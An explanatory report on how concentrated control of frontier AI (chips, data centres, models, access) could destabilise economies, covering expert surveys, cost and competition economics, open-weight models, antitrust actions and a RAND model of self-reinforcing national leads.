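# How concentrated control of advanced AI could destabilise economies

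## What the worry is, and the terms it uses

A few companies, nearly all in the United States and China, build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some economists and AI researchers fear that this concentration could seriously damage economies once the systems can do most paid work. One worry is that the systems' owners could collect income that now goes to wages. Another is dependence, since a country whose hospitals and banks run on a foreign company's AI would be in trouble if that company or its government stopped the service. A third is that a lead in AI helps its holder build still better AI, so that followers never catch up.

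### The technology

The argument depends on the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no settled definition. For questions about economies, the most useful definition is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work that people do for pay, at least as well as they do it. That includes the work of accountants and claims managers as well as programmers. An employer could then, in principle, pay for AI to do the work instead of people. Other definitions are less strict. The Millennium Project, a futures-research organisation, counts any system that matches or surpasses human intelligence across a broad range of tasks (*High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations*, 2025). Its chief executive, Glenn, acknowledges in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) that on a definition of that sort "some say we have achieved AGI".

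A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. It is an enormous set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers adjust during training until the model performs well. Training and running it take compute, meaning chips, the data centres that house them, and running time. Most frontier developers keep the weights on machines they control and sell access over the internet, so a customer can use the model only for as long as the developer allows. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run them without the developer's permission. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the frontier by some months.

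The best AI systems of late 2026 work as agents, meaning they carry out long tasks by themselves, using software tools and correcting their own mistakes, sometimes in large teams. The evaluation group METR (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, found that public models succeed about half the time on checkable tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the figure on METR's tasks was about an hour. AI has also settled famous open problems in mathematics, and it writes most of the code at the leading laboratories.

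### What can be concentrated

People in this debate use "concentration" to mean at least three things. Concentration of capability means that few companies or countries can build or run the best AI. Concentration of ownership means that few people collect the profits. Concentration of control over access means that few companies or officials decide who may use the AI, and on what terms.

Capability, ownership and control over access can be concentrated to different degrees. Suppose one company is the world's only supplier of AGI, and forty million people each hold a tiny stake in it through their pension funds. Ownership is widely dispersed, but all the capability sits in one firm, whose managers can double the price or cut off a whole country within days. Now suppose the company publishes the model's weights and a dozen rivals run copies. Capability has spread, and the company can no longer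 refuse anyone the model. But if three families own most of the data centres that run the copies, they still receive a large part of the profit, and they could restrict access by refusing to rent out their chips. A government can also control access. If ten competing firms with millions of shareholders all need an export licence from the same ministry, that ministry controls foreigners' access even though neither capability nor ownership is concentrated.

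The distinction affects which remedies work. A tax that spreads AI profits among a country's citizens does nothing for a foreign country that has lost access to the AI. Breaking up a monopoly does little for equality if the same investors own all the resulting companies.

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* draws on the sociologist Max Weber to define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours even when others resist. The essay lists political, economic, military and technological forms of power, along with an "epistemic" form, which is control over facts and knowledge. By Weber's test, the ability to refuse access to advanced AI is a more direct kind of power than a shareholding, because a supplier can act alone while scattered shareholders have to agree with one another first.

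### What counts as destabilisation

Economic destabilisation means a large disruption of incomes, prices, trade, public finances or credit that normal policy does not quickly correct. Economies often absorb big changes with the help of such policy. For example, central banks cut interest rates in a recession, and unemployment insurance supports people between jobs. A disruption is destabilising when these tools are too slow or too small to correct it.

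Some of the feared disruptions would be sudden, and others would take decades. If a supplier withdraws the model on which a country's payment system depends, the damage starts within hours and everyone notices. A slower disruption could begin with two countries that have the same income per person, one growing at 2 per cent a year and the other, thanks to its own AI, at 6 per cent. After a year the gap is about 4 per cent, which would not look like a crisis. After twenty years the faster-growing country is more than twice as rich, since 1.06²⁰ ÷ 1.02²⁰ ≈ 2.16.

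The slower country in this example has still grown by almost half, so divergence alone is not destabilisation. It becomes destabilising if it takes away something the slower country relies on, such as its export markets or its tax base. The Center for Global Development's *Three Reasons Why AI May Widen Global Inequality* describes inequality between nations as a bigger and less explored concern than inequality within them. Catch-up growth has strengthened since the late 1980s, and poorer countries have been converging with richer ones since 2000. Wider inequality between nations would put that progress at risk. According to UN Geneva's *AI's $4.8 trillion future* (2025), the UN's trade and development body expects a global AI market of $4.8 trillion by 2033. It also warns that the benefits may stay with a privileged few, though a forecast of market size does not show how the gains will be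 divided.

Both sudden and slow losses can be either temporary or permanent. A two-week cut-off is sudden, but firms can make up most of what they lost once the service returns. If the same cut-off lasts two years, it may bankrupt them, and restoring the service will not bring them back. Slow losses can also be reversed. South Korea, for example, was far poorer than Western Europe in 1960 and has since closed most of the gap. The most pessimistic claims about AI imply that poorer countries will no longer be able to catch up in this way.

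### The warning to the Council of Presidents

An expert panel described the worry very broadly in its May 2025 report, *Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*. If AGI stays "in the hands of a few nations, corporations, or elite groups", the panel wrote, their economic dominance could become entrenched, with "global monopolies over intelligence, innovation, and industrial production". The panel also warned of "massive unemployment" and a "collapse of trust in institutions, scientific knowledge, and governance". It added that AGI could "heighten geopolitical instability in ways that increase systemic vulnerabilities", and that conflicts over it might escalate into war. David Wood reprinted the full passage on his blog, dw2, in *Governance of the transition to AGI* (2025).

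All six sentences in the passage contain the word "could", and none gives the probability or size of a harm. The panel also grouped together harms with different causes. If most people lost their jobs, the cause would be automation, which would have the same effect with fifty rival suppliers as with one. Concentration affects who receives the money that used to be wages, and whether anyone can make them share it.

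Jerome Glenn of the Millennium Project chaired the nine-person panel, which included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Lan Xue from China, and Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian co-founder of Skype. Its members are prominent, but the report's standing is limited because the Council of Presidents, which convened the panel, does not speak for member states. According to a 2009 United Nations document, the Council consists of former Presidents of the General Assembly, with the sitting President as an ex officio member. Three countries asked the Assembly in 2009 to grant the Council observer status, but withdrew the request after some delegations objected that the Council was not an intergovernmental organisation, according to the summary by the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)*.

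The Council was still hoping for that status sixteen years later. In the *Bratislava Declaration* (2025), the former presidents who make up the Council of Presidents of the United Nations General Assembly welcomed an interim version of the panel's report, asked the panel to finish it, and asked their chairman to send it to the President of the Assembly. They did not endorse the final text, and the declaration commits no government to anything. The panel had recommended a special session of the Assembly on AGI, which Glenn was still listing in May 2026 as something for member states to request. Glenn's *Work must begin today on forging international agreements on global governance* (2026) repeats the 2025 passage almost word for word, so it does not help to count it as a second warning.

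By then the Assembly had its own AI panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members it appointed in February 2026 (UNRIC, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*). In a message that Glenn quotes, Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, regrets that it has no working group on AGI and reports that its members worry much more about current harms, inequality and the concentration of power. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* reports this official panel's warning that the benefits of AI investment are increasingly going to a small number of companies and countries. The body with the better claim to speak for the UN therefore shares the concern about concentration, and people who are sceptical about AGI can share it too.

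### What 272 experts thought

Neither warning includes a probability. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate probabilities in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* by asking 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 AI risks over the five years to late 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and may then revise their answers. The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

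One of the 24 risks was "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits". To rate its severity, each expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or a global collapse of democracy. The average severity was 3.47 out of 5, the fourth highest, just behind three risks that tied on 3.49. The experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 18.0 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 12.1 to 24.8) if companies and governments carry on as they are.

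The experts then assumed that companies and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks, and the figure for power centralisation fell to 11 per cent. The figure for "competitive dynamics", the risk that developers race and cut corners, started slightly lower, at 16.6 per cent, and fell to 7. The experts seem to have thought power centralisation harder to reduce. One called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", arguing that the organisations developing AI are often also the best placed to capture its benefits.

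The 18 per cent is not the probability of destabilisation as defined above, and it is weaker evidence of that risk than it first seems. A loss of $100 billion is enough to count as catastrophic, which is under a tenth of one per cent of the more than $100 trillion the world economy produces each year. One participant, commenting on the neighbouring risk of inequality and unemployment, pointed out that a million software engineers on $100,000 each would reach that threshold by being out of work for a year, even in a future that was otherwise going well. The figure is also not purely economic, since a collapse of democracy counts as catastrophic too.

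Experts rated severity only for risks they claimed to know about, and 80 of the 272 claimed knowledge of power centralisation. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than forecasters with good track records do, and that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their peers. About 79 per cent of the sample came from Europe or North America, although the question also concerns people elsewhere. As a partial check, all the experts, whatever their field, could name up to three risks that concerned them most. Power centralisation was named by 23.5 per cent, whereas random picks would have produced at most 12.5 per cent. Only weapons and cyberattacks were named more often, at 26.8 per cent.

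The written comments suggest that the experts had quite different events in mind. One pictured big AI firms using their hold on chips and distribution to drive out start-ups, costing investors between $100 million and $10 billion. Another imagined AI wealth pushing land and housing prices beyond what ordinary buyers could afford, and a third the global south falling behind the north. The average of their answers therefore measures how worried they were, but is little guide to how likely any one of these events is. The researchers also left the policies in the "pragmatic" scenario unspecified, so the drop from 18 to 11 per cent does not measure the effect of any particular policy. The safest reading is that well-informed people in late 2025 placed this risk near the top of their list.

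### How one mechanism can feed another

There are five proposed mechanisms. A country with an early lead may use its AI to speed up its own research and pull further ahead. As AI takes over paid work, income may shift from wages to a few owners, who spend less of it, so demand weakens. Countries without frontier AI may lose exports and tax revenue while paying rent to foreign suppliers, and a supplier or its government may then cut them off. Investors may put so much money into a few AI companies that a fall in their shares damages credit across the economy. Finally, the owners may use their wealth to gain enough political influence to block measures that would correct the other problems. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes several of these links. It says that automation lowers the value of human labour and strengthens small groups with large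 AI workforces, and that a developer that automates AI research may leave all its rivals behind. These effects could reinforce each other. The leader's exports pay for more compute, which widens its lead and makes other countries more dependent on it. A cut-off then does more damage, and a severe enough one could bankrupt borrowers and the banks that lent to them. An essay on the forum LessWrong, also called *Extreme power concentration*, argues that economic, military and ideological power all tend to convert into political power. It considers political power the kind "most worth defending" for that reason, and also because it has been one of the classic means of distributing the other kinds more widely.

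## Why frontier AI gathers in few hands, and what competition can do

All five mechanisms depend on a few suppliers continuing to control the best AI. One reason to expect this is that the cost of building it favours whoever already has the most customers. The main reason to doubt it is that rivals have kept catching up with the leaders within months, often at much lower prices.

### Training costs and running costs

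The economist Anton Korinek and the technology researcher Jai Vipra set out the cost argument in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), which divides a developer's costs into three parts. The largest is pre-training, in which the model learns from an enormous body of data. Fine-tuning, which adapts the model to a particular use such as summarising patients' records, costs less. After that, the developer pays only to run the model. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the compute that trained Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. In 2024, OpenAI charged about $1 for 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) of output, which was probably close to what it cost to produce them.

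A made-up example shows why this favours large companies. Two companies each spend $6 billion training equally good models that last a year, and each pays $30 a year to serve one user. The large company has 300 million users, so training costs $20 per user and its total cost per user is $50. The small company has 10 million users, so those figures are $600 and $630. If both charge $60 a year, the large company makes $3 billion and the small one loses $5.7 billion. Each user contributes $30 towards training after the cost of serving them, so the small company would need 200 million users to break even.

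The same arithmetic limits how many suppliers a market can support. If customers together pay $60 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, ten companies can each recover a $6 billion training bill. If the training bill then triples while the $60 billion doubles, only six can. Korinek and Vipra report that spending on compute for frontier systems grew about threefold a year over 15 years. The number of surviving suppliers depends heavily on whether training bills or the market will grow faster in future, a question they leave open.

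AI also has unusually large economies of scope, meaning savings from using one product in many markets. A carmaker that wants to sell refrigerators has to design a new product, but an AI developer can sell the same model to copy-editors, travel agents, programmers and clinics with some fine-tuning for each, spreading the cost of training it across several industries.

Newcomers also struggle to get what they need for training. Very few companies make advanced chips. Large technology companies own much of the data that people generate online, and many publishers now block the crawlers that collect text for training. One survey that Korinek and Vipra cite found that 79 per cent of US news sites blocked OpenAI's crawler. Experienced researchers prefer employers with plenty of compute and good colleagues, so a new company has to pay them extra to move.

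### Why prices fell anyway

Korinek and Vipra nevertheless found fierce competition. When they circulated a first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had produced a better model than the original GPT-4. On a popular ranking in which users compare two models' answers, OpenAI's best model had only a 55.3 per cent chance of beating Google's. OpenAI had also cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92 per cent in under 20 months.

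Companies with high fixed costs can still end up in a price war, and they lose more when they do. If two products are nearly identical, either seller can win most of the other's customers by charging slightly less. The undercutting stops only when the price reaches the cost of serving one more customer, which economists call Bertrand competition. In the example above, the price would fall to $30, and both companies would lose the full $6 billion they spent on training. Korinek and Vipra thought the AI market of 2024 was close to this.

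Companies can survive such losses only while investors cover them. Korinek and Vipra point out that many digital platforms went through years of rapid entry and heavy losses before a shake-out left one or a few survivors earning monopoly rents. Investors paid for the losses because they hoped to own a survivor. Low prices in 2024 are therefore good evidence that no supplier had market power that year, but weak evidence about what happens once investors stop covering losses.

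### Tipping and vertical integration

A market tips when having more customers makes a supplier better or cheaper, so it wins still more customers until its rivals give up. Economies of scale can cause this, and in AI they are very large. Network effects helped Facebook because people wanted to be where their friends were, but they are much weaker in AI, since one person gains little when another joins ChatGPT. Customers' conversations do provide training data, but Korinek and Vipra think that such data is not the main source of improvement. Inertia matters more, because people used to one assistant often do not try another.

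AI also has a source of market tipping that older platforms lacked. A laboratory with a better internal model can use it to write code and run experiments, and so finish the next model sooner. Korinek and Vipra argue that this could let the leader pull steadily further ahead, unless further progress becomes difficult too quickly. The same feedback may operate between countries, as the next section explains.

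The other route to concentration is vertical integration, in which one company controls successive stages of production, such as chips, data centres, models and the office software that uses them. Such a company could deny rivals something they need. Korinek and Vipra's main example was Microsoft, which was the only cloud company allowed to supply OpenAI and was also developing competing models. They warned that it could use this position to "strangle" OpenAI. Integration can also reduce costs. A cloud company that buys Nvidia's chips pays Nvidia's profit margin and then adds its own, whereas Google designs many of its own chips and can avoid Nvidia's margin on those. Customers gain if Google passes the saving on.

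### Who held what in 2026

Concentration is greatest in chips. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that Nvidia had 98 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, in early 2024. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese rival, will produce about one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia, based on the number of chips each company makes and the performance of each chip. Google, Amazon and others also design chips, so this ratio does not show Nvidia's share of the whole market.

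Smuggling would not close the gap. Epoch AI, the research group that published Somala and Bye's work, expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much of the fast memory that AI chips need as Huawei in 2028, and to get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply, it would match Nvidia's memory but produce only about a ninth of the compute.

Data centres are less concentrated by country. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts end-2026 capacity at 56 gigawatts in the United States and over 24 in China. The rest of Asia and the Pacific has about 15, Europe, the Middle East and Africa together about 14, and Latin America about 2. The United States has half of the total and China a little over a fifth. These figures cover all data centres, including many that do no AI work. Earlier published estimates for China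 differ from one another by a factor of 15.

Electrical capacity also overstates China's position in AI, because China's chips do less computing with the same power. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, a unit based on the performance of Nvidia's H100 chip. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units visible in satellite images, used the heat these could remove to estimate how much power the computers could draw, and estimated from Huawei's sales which chips were inside. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power.

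The estimate for Horinger is very uncertain, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, but even the top of that range is only about an eighth of the capacity of Colossus 2, the American leader. Two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger, but none that Cottier and Bye examined comes near Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

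The company with the largest AI data centre has changed often. According to Epoch AI, the record for size has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and five companies, all American, have held it: Google, SpaceXAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The record in August 2024 was 80,000 H100-equivalents, almost exactly Horinger's size today, so on this measure one of China's biggest sites is more than two years behind. The record-holders also rent data centres to rival developers. For example, Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1, although SpaceXAI develops models too.

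The best models come from a similarly short list of companies, but customers' money seems to go to even fewer. According to an estimate in Korinek and Vipra's paper, OpenAI took 39 per cent of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023, and Microsoft, which was selling OpenAI's technology, took another 30 per cent. Google had 7 per cent, and Anthropic was too small to be listed separately. By August 2026, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) described an "OpenAI-Anthropic duopoly" and put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. Anthropic became a joint leader in under three years, so the market was open to at least one challenger, though it remained concentrated.

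Usage looks different from revenue. Cloutier and colleagues note that Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day. That is twice the volume OpenAI sold to software developers through its programming interface at the end of March, though the two figures come from different months. A token from an open model also usually costs much less, so Fireworks may be earning far less than OpenAI does from those sales.

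The most detailed figures on AI talent stop in 2022. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, followed AI workers who changed employer in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. The top tenth of firms received 73.0 per cent of these moves in 2022, up from 55.8 per cent in 2010. Hiring for other jobs was more concentrated, at about 83 per cent. The leading firms also changed more often in AI than in other work. In the United States, 72.6 per cent of the most central firms in AI hiring kept that position from one year to the next, compared with 90.5 per cent for other jobs. The data cover ordinary AI jobs at banks and retailers as well as frontier research, where a few hundred people may matter far more than the rest.

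The closer a layer is to the customer, the easier it has been to challenge the leader. Anthropic and xAI became serious model developers within a few years, but no comparable challenger to Nvidia has emerged in chips. Controlling chips would therefore be the most effective way for a company or government to restrict other people's access to AI.

### How capability spreads

The biggest weakness in the simple cost argument is that followers do not have to repeat everything the leader did. They know which methods worked, and they can use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. In the earlier example, the small company lost heavily because it paid the full $6 billion. If it could reach similar quality for $300 million, training would cost it $30 per user and its total cost per user would be $60, the same as the large company's price. It could then match that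 price and break even with a thirtieth of the large company's customers.

Customers who do not need the best model also have cheap alternatives. Cloutier and colleagues judge that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. They describe a fear that AI models will become a commodity if open ones stay good enough at a fraction of the cost. A cheap model may well be enough for sorting customer complaints, for example, so the supplier of the best model can charge high prices only for work that other models cannot do reliably.

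Prices for open-weight models tend to stay low, because any company with suitable chips can run them and compete to sell the service. As of 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open model's score on a common index and looked up when a closed model had first reached it. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China, matched a score that Anthropic had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

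The gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. It was 64 days for Kimi when its weights came out on 4 November. An average is steadier, and Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, which *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes as slightly wider than in October 2025. These figures show no clear sign that open models are catching up completely or that the leaders are pulling away. Neither measure includes models that laboratories keep for their own use, so the true lag is probably longer.

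American firms have adopted these models in large numbers, according to a report published on 20 November 2026 by John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, two Republican committee chairs in the US House of Representatives. They announced it in the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), after investigating Airbnb, the delivery firm DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and that DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models.

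Both companies told the investigators that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing. This is a very strong limit on monopoly pricing, because a closed supplier that raises its price has to compete with a free download. Spending figures therefore also miss much of the use. The chairs concluded that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy, but a sample of three companies, chosen by the investigators, is not enough to establish how widely.

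The chairs regard this as a danger. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner committee compare Chinese models to the cheap Huawei and ZTE telephone equipment that American carriers bought and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove. They argue that state support lets Chinese developers operate at a loss, and that licence terms are already becoming stricter, with some new licences requiring large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model within a larger system could take six months.

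The comparison with telephone equipment is only partly right. DoorDash can keep running the copy it has, whatever happens in Beijing. It could lose access to the next version, or have to pay for it. This dependence is real, but its effects would be slower and milder than those of depending on a model that runs on someone else's machines.

Imitation may be getting harder. The chairs wrote that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter that relays reporting by The Information, OpenAI and Anthropic began policing distillation much more aggressively in September. In November a new American rule restricted Chinese firms' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. Such chips had been vital in training Moonshot's Kimi K3. Researchers at the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek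 reportedly estimated in October that the gap between the best American and Chinese models, then three to six months, could grow to nine months if distillation stopped completely.

If they are right, part of the competition that now holds prices down depends on copying that the leaders are trying to prevent. A nine-month lag would still leave followers in the market, but the leader would have nine months, rather than the three that Kimi's current lag allows, to charge what it likes for work that older models cannot do.

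### What competition policy has managed so far

Competition authorities can try to stop the leading AI companies from buying their challengers, tying up suppliers or making it difficult for customers to leave, though they cannot make training cheap. Their record in 2025 and 2026 is mixed.

Merger review works best before a deal closes, but AI companies have found ways to combine that are hard to classify as mergers. Korinek and Vipra call these deals "acquisitions-by-proxy". In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection and paid $650 million for a licence, but Inflection continued to exist as a company. In December 2025 Nvidia made a similar deal in chips, the part of the industry where new competitors are scarcest. It licensed the technology of Groq, a rival chip designer, and hired its founder.

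After reviewing Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI for more than a year, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in March 2025 that it could not investigate the partnership as a merger. It found that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since moved from influence to control. The legal test requires a change in control, and a company can become very dependent on its investor without one.

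Waiting for proof of harm also has problems. In November 2025 a US federal judge, James Boasberg, rejected the Federal Trade Commission's attempt to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. He ruled that the Commission had not shown that Meta held a monopoly at the time of the case, given competition from TikTok and YouTube. A remedy that arrives eleven years after a purchase would be of little use in a market where the leading model changes several times a year. Korinek and Vipra therefore favour stronger powers to block acquisitions in advance. However, authorities would sometimes block harmless deals, and founders who hope to sell their companies might find it harder to raise money.

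Exclusive cloud contracts have loosened, mostly without a regulator's order. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI, keeping only the right to match other offers, and in October it gave that up too. OpenAI needed more compute than one supplier could provide. In the same October agreement, OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, so the two remain closely tied. A ban on exclusivity would have prevented the arrangement that worried Korinek and Vipra, but not a purchase commitment of that size.

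The courts have acted more directly on distribution. Judge Amit Mehta had found that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. In September 2025, he barred the company from making exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine, Chrome browser or Gemini AI app, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. He refused to make it sell Chrome, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. Google can still pay phone makers to feature its products. The order on Gemini applies to a market that Google did not yet dominate.

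Interoperability means products from different suppliers work together, so customers can switch or use several at once. Korinek and Vipra suggest common standards for the interfaces through which business software calls an AI model. A firm could then change supplier without rewriting its programs. They also suggest that dominant suppliers might have to serve all similar customers on the same terms, as electricity companies do.

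Europe has been testing a related idea on WhatsApp. Meta changed its terms to keep rival AI assistants off the service from January 2026, but kept its own assistant there. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the change in December 2025, and in February 2026 the European Commission told Meta it intended to impose interim measures of its own. Interim measures suit AI well because they take effect before the main case ends. The European Union's Digital Markets Act, which sets rules in advance for large platforms, may be too slow. Korinek and Vipra note that a company has to meet the Act's criteria for three years before the rules apply.

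Supporting open-weight models would probably help competition most, because one developer pays the fixed cost of training and everyone else can start from the result. The House chairs found that no American open-weight model offered what customers wanted at a competitive price, and they recommend building an American alternative to the Chinese models. Amazon released Ergo eleven days after their report appeared, but by Raschka's measure it is about three months behind the leading Chinese model, so the chairs' complaint still partly holds.

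Open-weight models earn nothing directly, so someone has to keep paying for them. Meta could give away its earlier Llama models because it makes its money from advertising, and Chinese developers have state support, but either could stop releasing models this way. Open weights also do nothing to reduce the concentration of chips. Overall, competition policy has had the least effect in the most concentrated parts of the industry.

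### The danger of open release

The main objection to open weights is that they also spread dangerous capabilities. A company that runs its own model can refuse to help a criminal and close the account. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall the copies, and anyone can remove the model's safeguards. The House chairs say removing them costs a few thousand dollars in compute.

Most of the evidence concerns cyberattacks. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in June 2026, and found that it trailed the best closed models by four to seven months. Earlier open models had trailed by six to ten. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. The House chairs cite a more worrying report, in which an American developer found that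 Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, a closed model that had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

An American developer of closed models has a commercial interest in such a finding. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the gap for Zhipu's GLM-5.3 at six to seven months. The estimates differ by a month or two, but all of them imply that within about half a year, a free download will be able to do to a computer network what the best closed models can do today.

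Supporters of open release reply that the people protecting networks need these models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, called this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

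Papadatos is right about the hospital, but the lag gives it more than a week. If closed developers let defenders use a new model first, software makers have several months to find and repair the weaknesses that an open model will later expose. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly organisations install the repairs, and hospitals are often slow. The argument is much weaker for biological weapons, where there may be no equivalent of a software update.

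An American ban on open release would not remove the danger, because the most capable open models are Chinese. Zhipu continues to publish its models despite being on the US government's list of restricted companies. A ban would mostly remove the American alternatives, leaving firms like DoorDash to choose between Chinese models and a few closed suppliers. Testing open models before release and withholding the ones that fail would reduce competition less, although this too would need China's cooperation to work fully.

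Korinek and Vipra accept that if AI becomes dangerous enough, governments may have to give up some of the benefits of a competitive market to keep it safe. They add that competition can make AI less safe by tempting developers to cut corners. A government that restricted frontier AI to a few trusted companies for these reasons would create the concentration described at the start of this section, and would need a way other than competition to control prices and guarantee access.

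## When one country's early lead becomes permanent

A country that takes an early lead in AI might keep it. It can use its better AI to do research, run more of its economy and earn the money for more chips, and each of these helps it build even better AI. A permanent lead would break the existing pattern, since followers in the AI industry have so far stayed within months of the leader and most earlier technologies eventually spread between countries.

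*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), written for RAND, an American research organisation, turns this worry into a mathematical model. A decisive economic advantage is a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until the follower has no realistic way to catch up. The term adapts "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom used for a lead big enough to allow world domination. Sytsma's version concerns income and leaves open whether the leading country would coerce others.

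Sytsma accepts that big technological leads have always eroded. The newsletter version of *Decisive Economic Advantage* cites Britain, which lost its monopoly on machinery despite trying to protect it, and DeepSeek, which seemed to match the best American models in January 2025 despite export controls. Sytsma replies that a country can catch up in AI models and still be far behind in using them or in the data centres that run them, so Sytsma's economic model treats these as separate gaps.

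### Four gaps and three equations

There are two economies, a leader and a follower. The technology gap, x, compares how productive their AI and other methods are. The deployment gap, z, compares their labour per person, counting both people and working AI as labour. The hardware gap, h, compares their capacity to run AI, including chips, data centres and electricity. The income gap, y, compares their income per person.

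Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio. Zero means the two economies are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. If investment responds quickly to new opportunities, the income gap is the sum of the technology and effective labour gaps (y = x + z), so a leader whose technology is twice as good and whose effective labour is twice as large has four times the follower's income. If investment responds slowly, about 70 per cent of the logarithmic income gap appears at once and the rest follows as the leader builds up capital.

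Three equations give the yearly change in the first three gaps:

change in x = φ + λx·x + β·z

change in z = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·(z − h)

change in h = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

The first symbol in each equation (φ, ξ or ψ) is the leader's head start, an outside push that lasts between three months and two years and then fades. Each λ sets how fast a gap between leader and follower shrinks or grows on its own. A negative λ means that the gap tends to close, because followers copy and invest. At −0.14, for example, half of it disappears in about five years. A positive λx means that better technology speeds up the leader's own progress by more than copying helps the follower. This is how the model represents an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI. Sytsma keeps λz and λh negative throughout.

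The remaining symbols link the gaps. Using AI widely produces data and experience that improve it (β), better AI gets used more widely (ρ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ). The last term of the second equation applies only when the leader's advantage in deployment (z) has outgrown its advantage in hardware (h). The hardware shortage then holds deployment back with a strength of τ. In that case h also replaces z in the first equation, because AI without chips to run on produces no data or experience.

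### Two ways to diverge without an intelligence explosion

Suppose the head start is over, hardware is plentiful, and both λx and λz are negative, so that each gap would close if left alone. Now imagine a deployment gap of 1. It adds β a year to the technology gap, which meanwhile shrinks by |λx| times its own size. The two effects balance when x = β ÷ |λx|. By the same reasoning, a technology gap of that size can sustain a deployment gap of ρx ÷ |λz|, which works out as βρ ÷ (λx·λz). If the answer is more than 1, the loop returns a bigger deployment gap than it started with, and both gaps go on growing. The condition for divergence is therefore:

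βρ > λx·λz

Sytsma calls this the development flywheel. When hardware is scarce, the loop runs through income instead. A hardware gap of 1 sustains a technology gap of β ÷ |λx|, as before. The income gap is now x + h, so the third equation becomes μx + (λh + μ)h. The extra μ is there because the hardware lead itself brings in income, which pays for some of its own upkeep. Going once round the loop gives:

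βμ > λx·(λh + μ)

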